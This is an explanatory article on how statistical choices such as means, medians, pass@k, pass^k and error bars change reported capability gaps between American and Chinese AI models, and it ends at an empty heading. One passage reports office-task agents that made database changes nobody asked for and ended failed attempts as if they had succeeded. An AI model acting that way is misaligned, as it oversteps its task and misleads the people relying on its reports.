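# How Statistical Aggregation Choices Change Reported Capability Gaps Between Frontier and Follower AI Models

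## What a capability gap is and how one is computed

A capability gap is the reported difference in measured ability between two groups of AI models, one of which includes the most capable models at the time. In headlines, the two groups are usually American and Chinese models, and in 2026 there were several different estimates of the gap between them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reported that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and on 1 May placed it about eight months behind. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. At the end of May, Epoch AI also published a lag of four months, which measures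 how far models that anyone can download trail those that companies don't release for download. This lag is easy to confuse with the other three estimates because the leading downloadable models are mostly Chinese.

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. So for roughly the same months, one publisher reported a gap of 2.7 percent and another reported one several times as large. A week after the China Daily article, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to the dated list on its *Open-weight models* page.

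Each of these numbers comes out of a chain of calculations, and at every step the publisher had more than one reasonable choice.

### The groups and the ability

A frontier model is the most capable model at a given date, and a follower model is one from the group that trails. Some publishers define "frontier" differently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) counts a model as "frontier" if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country, so a Chinese model can be a frontier model in CAISI's charts and still be a follower of the American ones.

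Publishers compare countries, individual laboratories, or open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can run a copy. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier is closed, so the comparison between countries overlaps heavily, though not completely, with the one between open and closed models. Stanford HAI takes its scores from the Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by human votes on their answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model led with 1,503 points. It was 22 points ahead of OpenAI, 39 ahead of the best Chinese model (1,464), and 49 ahead of the best open-weight model (1,454), which was also Chinese. It was 79 ahead of DeepSeek (1,424), which had come within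 5 points of the American leader a year earlier.

The size of the gap depends just as much on which ability is measured. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025. In cyber tasks, it was similar to an American model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber tasks.

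### Benchmarks and attempts

Most gap figures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Among those CAISI uses, OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so marking is simple. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 real faults from public software projects, and a model has to fix the code well enough to pass tests. ExploitBench has 41 security holes in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit of up to 16 "flags" per hole, for results ranging from crashing the program to running the model's own code. The Arena uses votes instead of an answer key.

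An attempt is one run of a model at one task. The same model often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Z.ai reports on its page for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, that it used a temperature of 1.0 for its ExploitBench runs, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In those runs the model could exchange up to 300 rounds of commands and results with the computer it was attacking. One different word early on can lead to a different command, which can change the rest of the attempt.

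Besides chance, a score depends on the prompt wording, tools and budget that the evaluator chooses. On its mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Two evaluators who test the same model under different conditions can therefore get different scores and both be right.

### From attempts to a gap

Five steps lead from a pile of attempts to a headline.

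1. The evaluator summarises the attempts at a task into a task score. This can be the share of attempts that succeeded, the best result, or something stricter. Z.ai, for example, ran GLM-5.3 on three revisions of each ExploitBench task and credited the model with every capability that it reached in any of them.
2. The task scores become a benchmark score. Z.ai took the mean over all 41 tasks, which is the usual method. Other rules exist: for the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, CAISI reports a mean across tasks, while the benchmark's owners aggregate in their own way.
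3. The benchmark scores become a model score. CAISI fits a statistical model to results from 15 or 16 benchmarks, and Epoch AI builds an index from many. An evaluator with a single benchmark skips this step.
4. The model scores become a group score. Most publishers let a group's best model so far stand for the whole group. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's successive best models.
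5. The publisher sets the two group scores against each other and states the gap in a unit, such as points, percent, odds or months.

Let *x* stand for all the attempts by one group's models. The group score is *G* = *r*(*h*(*g*(*f*(*x*)))), where *f* turns attempts into task scores, *g* turns task scores into benchmark scores, *h* turns benchmark scores into model scores, and *r* picks from or averages the model scores. The gap is then *u*(*G* of the frontier group, *G* of the follower group), where *u* expresses the gap in a chosen unit. Changing *f* alone can change the gap, even when the attempts stay the same.

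The order of the steps also affects the score. Suppose an evaluator runs a whole benchmark four times. Taking the best attempt at each task and then averaging over tasks usually gives a higher score than averaging each run and then taking the best run, because the best attempts can come from different runs. It never gives a lower score. Either result could be reported as "best of four".

### Averages and their error

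The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score once they stand in order, and the maximum is the highest. These are school definitions, but they can give very different gaps on real data. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI lists scores on nine benchmarks for that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI combines them with its statistical model, but simple summaries of the same nine pairs of scores look like this:

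| Summary of nine benchmark scores | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.2 | 70.6 | 11.6 |
| Median | 81.0 | 75.3 | 5.7 |
| Maximum | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |

The mean depends on every score, so it reflects the two tests on which GLM-5.2 did far worse, trailing by 36 points on moving software from one programming language to another and by 31 on a set of hacking challenges. A few extreme scores affect the median much less. The maximum here comes from the 30 mathematics problems, which both models solve almost perfectly, and is a poor guide to performance on anything else. Nobody would publish that comparison, but taking a maximum at some other step of the chain is common.

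Each of these scores also depends partly on luck, because the tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its makers might have written, and the attempts are a sample of what the model might have done. The standard error is the typical size of the error that this sampling causes. For a benchmark of *n* independent tasks, each passed or failed once, with a pass rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The hacking set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 challenges, and GLM-5.2 completed 39.3 percent of them. The formula gives √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the margin CAISI reports with the score. Because the formula takes the square root of *n*, halving the error requires four times as many tasks.

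For large samples, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For GLM-5.2 on this test, it runs from about 34 to 45 percent. The "95 percent" means that if evaluators repeatedly drew new samples of tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true pass rate.

When the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, so the gap has a wider interval than either score. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 48.4 percent of the same challenges, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is 9.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.2. The interval for that lead runs from about 1 point to about 17, which a headline of "nine points behind" would leave out. Both models worked on the same 285 challenges,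 so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the interval somewhat.

Publishers sometimes give an interval for the gap itself. Epoch AI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points on its index, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. A 90 percent interval is narrower than a 95 percent interval from the same data, so readers need to check the levels before comparing two publishers' ranges.

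A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If a developer trained its model on the benchmark's questions (which is called contamination), the score is too high even if the interval around it is narrow.

### An invented example

This example compares two imaginary models, one from a frontier group and one from a follower group, on a benchmark with five tasks. Each model attempts each task four times. The table gives the number of successes.

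| Task | Frontier model | Follower model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

One evaluator scores each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. The frontier model scores 100, 100, 100, 75 and 0 percent on the five tasks, for a mean of 75 percent. The follower scores 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent, for a mean of 50 percent. Because there is only one benchmark and one model in each group, these means are also the model scores and the group scores. The gap is 25 percentage points.

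A second evaluator counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded. By this rule, each model solves A, B, C and D and fails E, so both score 80 percent and there is no gap.

Both evaluators' choices are reasonable. The first evaluator measures what a person gets if they give the model a task once and must accept the result. The second measures what a person can get with four tries if they can recognise a success, which is roughly the position of an attacker looking for one exploit that works. A reader who sees "25 points behind" in one place and "level" in another may wrongly conclude that one of the evaluators made a mistake, or that the follower caught up in between.

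Small changes in later steps also change the result. If the first evaluator keeps the same task scores but takes their median instead of their mean, the frontier model scores 100 and the follower 50, so the gap doubles to 50 points. If she keeps the mean but reports the gap as a proportion, the follower scores a third lower, since 50 is two thirds of 75. To express the gap in months, she needs the date on which the frontier group first had a model that scored 50 percent. If that was nine months before the test, the follower is nine months behind by the first evaluator's scoring and not behind at all by the second's.

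The first evaluator's 25-point gap is also quite uncertain. The frontier model leads by 0, 25, 50, 50 and 0 points on the five tasks. The standard deviation of these leads, a measure of their spread, is 25 points, and dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 11. The usual multiplier of 1.96, which is meant for large samples, gives a 95 percent interval of 3 to 47 points, so the evaluator can report that the frontier model is ahead. The textbook multiplier for five tasks is 2.78, which gives an interval of −6 to 56 points, and that interval includes zero.

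## Repeated attempts: mean, best, median and every-time success

In the invented example, two evaluators worked from the same forty attempts, but one found a gap of 25 points and the other found none. They differed only in how they combined the four attempts at each task into one score. Evaluators mostly choose among four rules for this step.

The mean is the share of attempts that succeed. It estimates the pass rate *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it scores a model by its best result. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. The median is the result of the middle attempt when attempts are ranked by result.

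Suppose a model succeeds at one task with probability *p* every time, and no attempt influences another. The chance of *k* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and at least one success happens in all other cases:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.5 and four attempts, pass@4 is 94 percent and pass^4 is 6 percent. With a single attempt, both equal *p*.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model, and reported its results on 164 Python problems. The paper took the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and showed how to estimate it properly. Pass@k suits programming because unit tests, small programs that check other programs, can identify a working answer among many bad ones.

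Customer service is different because each customer meets the model once, so a later success doesn't help a customer the model has already failed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task. The benchmark has a model act as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, with a second model playing the customer. GPT-4o, then among the best models, handled about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25 percent chance of handling a task eight times out of eight.

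### What each rule does to a gap

The table shows the gap in percentage points between two models on one task. In the middle column the frontier model succeeds on 80 percent of attempts and the follower on 60. In the right-hand column the task is hard, and they succeed on 10 and 2 percent.

| Rule | 80% against 60% | 10% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (*p*) | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| At least one of three (pass@3) | 5.6 | 21.2 |
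| Median of three | 24.8 | 2.7 |
| All three (pass^3) | 29.6 | 0.1 |
| At least one of ten (pass@10) | 0.0 | 46.8 |

Under pass@k, the gap is the difference between the two models' chances of failing every time. On the easy task, both chances shrink towards zero as attempts accumulate, so the gap disappears. On the hard task, each model's small chance of success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and so does the gap. The gap stops growing at some point, because with hundreds of attempts both models would eventually succeed. Pass^k instead widens gaps between models that usually succeed and shrinks gaps between models that usually fail.

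The turning points follow from the slopes of the two formulas. Pass@k multiplies a small gap near pass rate *p* by about *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹, and pass^k multiplies it by about *k* *p*ᵏ⁻¹. Pass@3 widens a small gap when both models succeed less than about 42 percent of the time, and narrows it above that. Pass^3 widens it above about 58 percent, and both narrow it in between. With ten attempts, the turning points are about 23 and 77 percent.

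When attempts can only pass or fail, the median is 1 if more than half of them pass and 0 if more than half fail. With many attempts, it therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at *p* = 0.5. Two models with pass rates of 51 and 49 percent have medians 100 points apart, while two models with pass rates of 49 and 1 percent have the same median. Medians make more sense for results on a scale, such as the number of steps completed or the minutes taken.

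On a single task, none of these rules can put the follower ahead of the frontier model, because none of them falls as *p* rises. The follower can come out ahead only if the evaluator averages over several tasks.

### Estimating the scores from counts

Nobody knows a model's true *p*. An evaluator runs a task *n* times and counts *c* successes. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. Of these choices, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain nothing but failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain nothing but successes. The estimates are

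pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Both use every attempt and are unbiased, meaning that they come out right on average over many repeats of the whole experiment. Chen and colleagues warn that running a task *k* times and recording whether any attempt passed gives very noisy results, and they ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

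Putting *c*/*n* into the original formulas instead gives a pass@k that is too low on average and a pass^k that is too high, because the formulas are curved and errors in *c*/*n* don't cancel out. With 1 success in 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@3 is 30 percent, while the substitution gives 27 percent. The difference can be much larger for pass^k. If a model succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is zero, while the substitution gives 36 percent. The substitution can still be useful for comparing models on hard tasks, because the unbiased estimate of pass^k is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes and so hardly separates one model from another.

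Whichever estimate an evaluator uses, she has to compute it for each task and then average across tasks. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 40 percent chance on every task. The first model has the higher mean, 50 percent against 40. Its pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50 percent, because repeated attempts don't change its results. The second model's pass@3 is 78 percent and its pass^3 is 6 percent. If an evaluator pooled all the attempts and put the first model's 50 percent mean into the formulas, she would report a pass@3 of 88 percent and a pass^3 of 13 percent, when both are 50. Differences between tasks also explain the τ-bench result. If GPT-4o had had a 61 percent chance on every task, it would have solved about 2 percent of them in all eight attempts, but it solved about 25 percent.

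The formulas also give wrong results if *n* counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes software that treats the unit tests run on a single answer as separate attempts. One agent passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both pass 40 percent, but the formula gives them pass@5 scores of 97.6 and 100 percent, even though each agent made only one attempt.

If the marking gives partial credit, the evaluator must also decide what score counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), applies a threshold of 0.75 to the best and the worst run of each task. It also compares the rankings produced by other thresholds with its original pass^3 (worst-run) ranking, using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.89 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.93 at 0.80, but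 it fell to 0.74 at 0.90, so the strictest threshold reordered a fair number of models.

### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest data on how these rules affect the scores of American and Chinese models, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 office tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to a system. A program checks the company's database at the end, and the attempt fails if any record is wrong, missing or changed without reason. Each of 18 models tried each task 20 times. The last column below shows the share of tasks with 20 successes, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

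| Model | Pass rate (%) | Solved at least once in 20 (%) | Solved all 20 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (US) | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (China) | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

Claude Opus 5, the best American model by pass rate, leads Kimi K3, the best Chinese one, by 9 points on a single attempt. It leads by 34 points if all 20 attempts must succeed, but trails by 15 if one success in 20 is enough (pass@20). That 15-point gap is well outside the margins of error. If each country is represented by its best model at pass@20, Kimi K3 still comes first, but only 3 points ahead of GPT-5.4. The 95 percent intervals for those two scores overlap, so their order is uncertain.

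The reversal occurs because Opus 5's results were more consistent across attempts than Kimi K3's. Opus 5 got the same result on all 20 attempts at 347 of the 507 tasks, solving 241 every time and failing 106 every time. Kimi K3 did so on only 99 tasks, solving 68 every time and failing 31 every time, and had mixed results on the other 408. GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer comparison because its pass rate is within a point of Kimi K3's. Astra is 32 points ahead of Kimi K3 when every attempt must succeed and 23 points behind when one success is enough.

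Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6 percent for Kimi K3 because they use the shortcut. Their figure for Opus 5, 47.53 percent, matches 241 out of 507, so it appears to be the unbiased estimate. The published gap of 30 points therefore seems to mix two estimators. Using the same estimator for both models gives a gap of 34 points.

Technical faults matter more under pass^k than under other rules. Li and colleagues retry requests that hit temporary server faults, then count any remaining system errors as failures. If 1 percent of attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the model, a model that would otherwise always succeed would pass all 20 attempts only 82 percent of the time. The same fault rate would have almost no effect on pass@20. If an evaluator reaches the frontier model through one company's servers and the follower through another's, different fault rates could create part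 of a pass^20 gap.

A model's consistency also depends on the benchmark. On these office tasks, GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol, solving 231 tasks every time against Sol's 82. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing, reports the opposite. Both models pass 44 percent of the time on one attempt, but over eight attempts Astra is more likely to pass at least once (76 against 64 percent) and less likely to pass every time (13 against 18 percent).

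### Measuring consistency directly

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to separate consistency from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each task, they took the share *p̂* of attempts that succeeded and computed (2*p̂* − 1)², then averaged over tasks. This "outcome consistency" is 1 if every attempt at a task ends the same way, even if all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Five attempts can produce lopsided splits by chance, so a model with a true 50 percent chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average.

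The study found that models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly on GAIA and moderately on τ-bench, while accuracy rose faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which should remove randomness in word choice, but results still varied from run to run. They attributed this to causes such as arithmetic rounding and changing server loads. All 15 models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the study doesn't measure a gap between countries.

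With two attempts, pass@2 (at least one success) is above the pass rate by the same amount that pass^2 (two successes) is below it. With five recorded attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of that amount is 5/16 of (1 − outcome consistency). The online results in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover 13 agents, whose outcome consistency ranges from 0.31 to 0.77. One agent has an accuracy of 80.8 percent and a consistency of 0.65, and another has 78.5 percent and 0.50. The first is 2.3 points ahead on a single attempt and 7.0 ahead under pass^2 (69.8 against 62.8), but 2.4 behind under pass@2 (91.7 against 94.1). With only 26 tasks, all three differences could be noise, but the direction of the shift follows from the formula.

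Errors in the benchmark also affect these numbers. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* has results for all 50 airline tasks, 24 of which have known faults such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that always answers correctly fails every time, which counts as perfect consistency, and better agents lose points they should have earned. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of the 13 agents is 37.5 points on the full set and 51 points on the 26 tasks without known faults.

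### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. One test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, from first access to data theft, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in 1 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In earlier tests, the most capable American models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

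Because the counts are public, anyone can apply all the rules to them. The scores for three attempts use the unbiased formulas.

| Rule | Kimi K3 (1 of 10) | US model (6 of 10) | US model (7 of 10) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in ten | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Mean | 10% | 60% | 70% | 50 to 60 |
| Median attempt | fails | succeeds | succeeds | 100 |
| pass@3 | 30% | 97% | 99% | 67 to 69 |
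| pass^3 | 0% | 17% | 29% | 17 to 29 |

The gap can range from zero to the maximum possible. Pass@3 widens it here, even though the American models are well above the turning point, because Kimi K3 is still far down on the steep part of the curve. Pass^3 narrows it because the American models can't reliably complete the chain three times in a row either, so both sides score low.

The agencies used two of these rules in the same document. They compared averages when they wrote that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models. They also wrote that completing the network was no longer exclusive to a small set of models, which follows from the first row. Both statements are true. The news site TechInformed based its headline on the second: *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

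The choice of American model also matters. UK AISI had earlier counted 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5. Against that model, Kimi K3's gap is 20 points by the mean and zero by the median, because the median attempt fails for both. With only ten attempts, a count of 1 in 10 is compatible with a wide range of true pass rates.

Another summary averages the furthest step each attempt reached, whether or not it finished the chain. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its gap to the American models is 11.5 steps, or 36 percent of the chain, which is smaller than the gap in mean completions. Kimi K3's average includes the one attempt that reached step 32, and the other nine averaged about 15. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 mostly missed those steps,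 so an average that counts every step equally probably understates how much work separated it from the leading American models.

A security agency that wants to know which attacks a model makes possible has good reason to look at the best attempt as well as the average. The two can differ widely. In UK AISI's paper on its simulated networks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of one attack chain with a budget of 10 million tokens, while the best single run in the study reached 22.

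### Taking the maximum of a partial score

CAISI also uses a maximum in PortBench, which tests how well models move software between programming languages. The score is the "maximum percentage of hidden test cases" that the ported software passed, and GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points.

CAISI's description of PortBench leaves open whether the maximum is taken over several attempts at the same task or over several versions that the model wrote during one attempt. If it is several attempts, the score is a best-of-*k* for partial credit, and the effect on the gap depends on how much each model's results vary. For results that follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the frontier model averages 78 with a standard deviation of 5 and the follower averages 40 with a standard deviation of 15. Taking the best of three raises the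 first to about 82 and the second to about 53, so the gap falls from 38 points to under 30. If both models varied equally, the maximum would raise both scores by the same amount and the gap would not change.

If the maximum is taken over versions within a single attempt, a user who receives only the final version might get something worse than the score implies, because the model can't see the hidden tests and doesn't know which version is best. CAISI's published standard errors, 4.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, don't show how much each model varies from attempt to attempt, because they also include differences between programs.

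### The "run it twice" argument

If extra attempts help a weaker model, perhaps a cheap follower model can match an expensive frontier model by trying more often. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, made this case with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR publishes time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes with a given probability. The author paired two Chinese models with American models of about the same date and took the tasks that the American model completed 50 or 80 percent of the time. From METR's fitted curves he read off the Chinese model's chance at the same length of task. The pass@k formula then gives the number of attempts the Chinese model needs:

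*n* = log(1 − *p* of the frontier model) / log(1 − *p* of the follower)

With two attempts, a follower needs a pass rate of about 29 percent to match a frontier model at 50 percent, and about 55 percent to match one at 80 percent. The author calculated that in all but one of the pairings, two attempts were enough and the Chinese model was still cheaper.

A commenter objected that the calculation assumed independent attempts and that running a model twice rarely helps so much. The author checked METR's results for individual tasks, most of which METR had run four to eight times, and conceded that the method was flawed. On tasks beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 almost always failed, while the American models sometimes succeeded. He still thought that extra attempts would help on tasks that both Kimi K2 and the American models could do.

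The dispute comes from two meanings of independence. Two fresh attempts at the same task can be independent of each other, but a pass rate of 29 percent read from a curve is an average over many tasks. Two attempts raise the score to 50 percent if the model has a 29 percent chance on each task, but leave it at 29 percent if the model always solves 29 percent of the tasks and never solves the others. Real models fall somewhere between, so the forum formula gives the most that extra attempts could achieve.

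On FinancialAuditBench, repeated attempts helped Kimi K3 much less than the forum formula predicts. Kimi K3 passed 29 percent of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts 50 percent with two attempts and 94 percent with eight, but the measured scores are 41 and 58 percent. Even with eight attempts, Kimi K3 didn't reach the 69 percent that Claude Opus 5.5 managed with one. The claim that extra attempts let a follower model match a frontier model's single attempt holds against weaker American models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 45 percent of the time with two attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 44 percent with one. The claim holds more widely on the office tasks of Li and colleagues, where Kimi K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

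All these pass@k figures depend on someone being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Chen and colleagues found that their Codex-S model solved 37.7 percent of the programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5 percent with 100 attempts and unit tests to pick out a correct one. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent, so about five sixths of the gain disappeared without the tests.

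Outside programming, a failed attempt often looks like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts at their office tasks and found that in 81 percent of them the model had changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally. The model's own confidence rating helps only a little. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task and measured how well the ratings separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the full τ-bench airline set, Princeton lists values from 0.44 to 0.67 for its 13 agents, although the set's faulty answer keys may have made accurate ratings look inaccurate.

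The second attempt must also start from the same state as the first. Li and colleagues reset their database before every attempt, which a real company can't do so easily, and 43 percent of the failed attempts had made changes that nobody asked for. Without a reset, a retry after such a failure would start from a damaged record. Hackers have a similar problem on a live network, where the first try may set off an alarm. On their own computer, they can try an exploit a hundred times and see at once which attempt works. UK AISI and CAISI point out that The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so counting repeated attempts makes more sense there than it would on a real network.

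The reported gap also depends on which models get extra attempts. On FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 40 points with one attempt each. The lead is 28 points if only Kimi K3 gets a second attempt, and 38 if both do. For GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a second attempt for both models widens the gap from 11 points to 13. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which asks models to modify laboratory procedures, also finds mixed effects. It reports the best of several answers because a scientist can compare them before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are indistinguishable with one answer, and Kimi K3 is ahead with ten. But Claude Opus 5, which leads both with one answer, gains more than Kimi K3 does. With ten answers, it recovers 39.5 percent of the credit it missed with one, compared with 31.5 percent for Kimi K3.

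The forum author gave only the follower a second attempt because of price, which is fair if the comparison is between equal budgets. When attempts are independent and successes are easy to recognise, a model that succeeds with probability *p* needs on average 1/*p* attempts per success. A follower that succeeds 30 percent of the time is then cheaper per solved task than a frontier model that succeeds 50 percent of the time, as long as its attempts cost less than 60 percent as much. Published cost figures don't always allow this calculation. When CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and the small American model GPT-5.4 mini, it counted only tasks that both models had solved, which left out the cost of the failed attempts that retrying involves.

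## Small numbers of tasks and attempts

Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best American models finished it in 6 and 7. With so few attempts, a second set of ten could easily have given different counts. All the attempts were also on a single network, and another network might have suited Kimi K3 better or worse. A score can therefore differ from a model's true ability because of attempt error, when the attempts happen to go well or badly, or task error, when the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit the model well or badly.

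### Task error and attempt error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard tools for separating the two errors into AI testing. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the *n* tasks of a benchmark as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar tasks. Each task has its own pass rate *pᵢ* for a given model. Write *B* for the variance of these pass rates between tasks, and *W* for the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is the variance of a single attempt within a task. If the model makes *K* attempts at every task, then

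variance of the benchmark mean = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

and the standard error is the square root. With one attempt per task, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall pass rate, so the formula reduces to the familiar √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts shrinks only *W*/(*nK*). In Miller's example, the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The table gives the standard error for this example, in percentage points, at three benchmark sizes.

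| Attempts per task | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

An evaluator with 200 attempts in total gets an error of 5.0 points from attempting 50 tasks four times each, and 3.5 points from attempting 200 tasks once each. Even unlimited attempts at 50 tasks give a worse estimate than one attempt at each of 200 tasks.

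Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate *W*. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it passes half the questions on every attempt and fails the rest every time. This eliminates *W* but triples *B* from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts can no longer reduce the error.

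Whether *B* belongs in the calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the tasks in the benchmark, so only attempt error matters. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar tasks, so task error matters as well and the intervals are wider. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that Chinese models trail in software engineering is about generalized accuracy, because it covers more than the 489 software faults in the benchmark.

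The balance between *B* and *W* varies from test to test. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other has arguments to judge valid or invalid. Results varied more from one table problem to the next than from one argument to the next. But the models were less consistent across attempts at the same argument, so extra attempts help more on the arguments.

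Miller's population of tasks is hypothetical, and nobody draws benchmark tasks from it at random. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 recent security holes chosen from a single program. *B*/*n* accounts for random sampling but not for bias in how the tasks were chosen, so an interval from this formula is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

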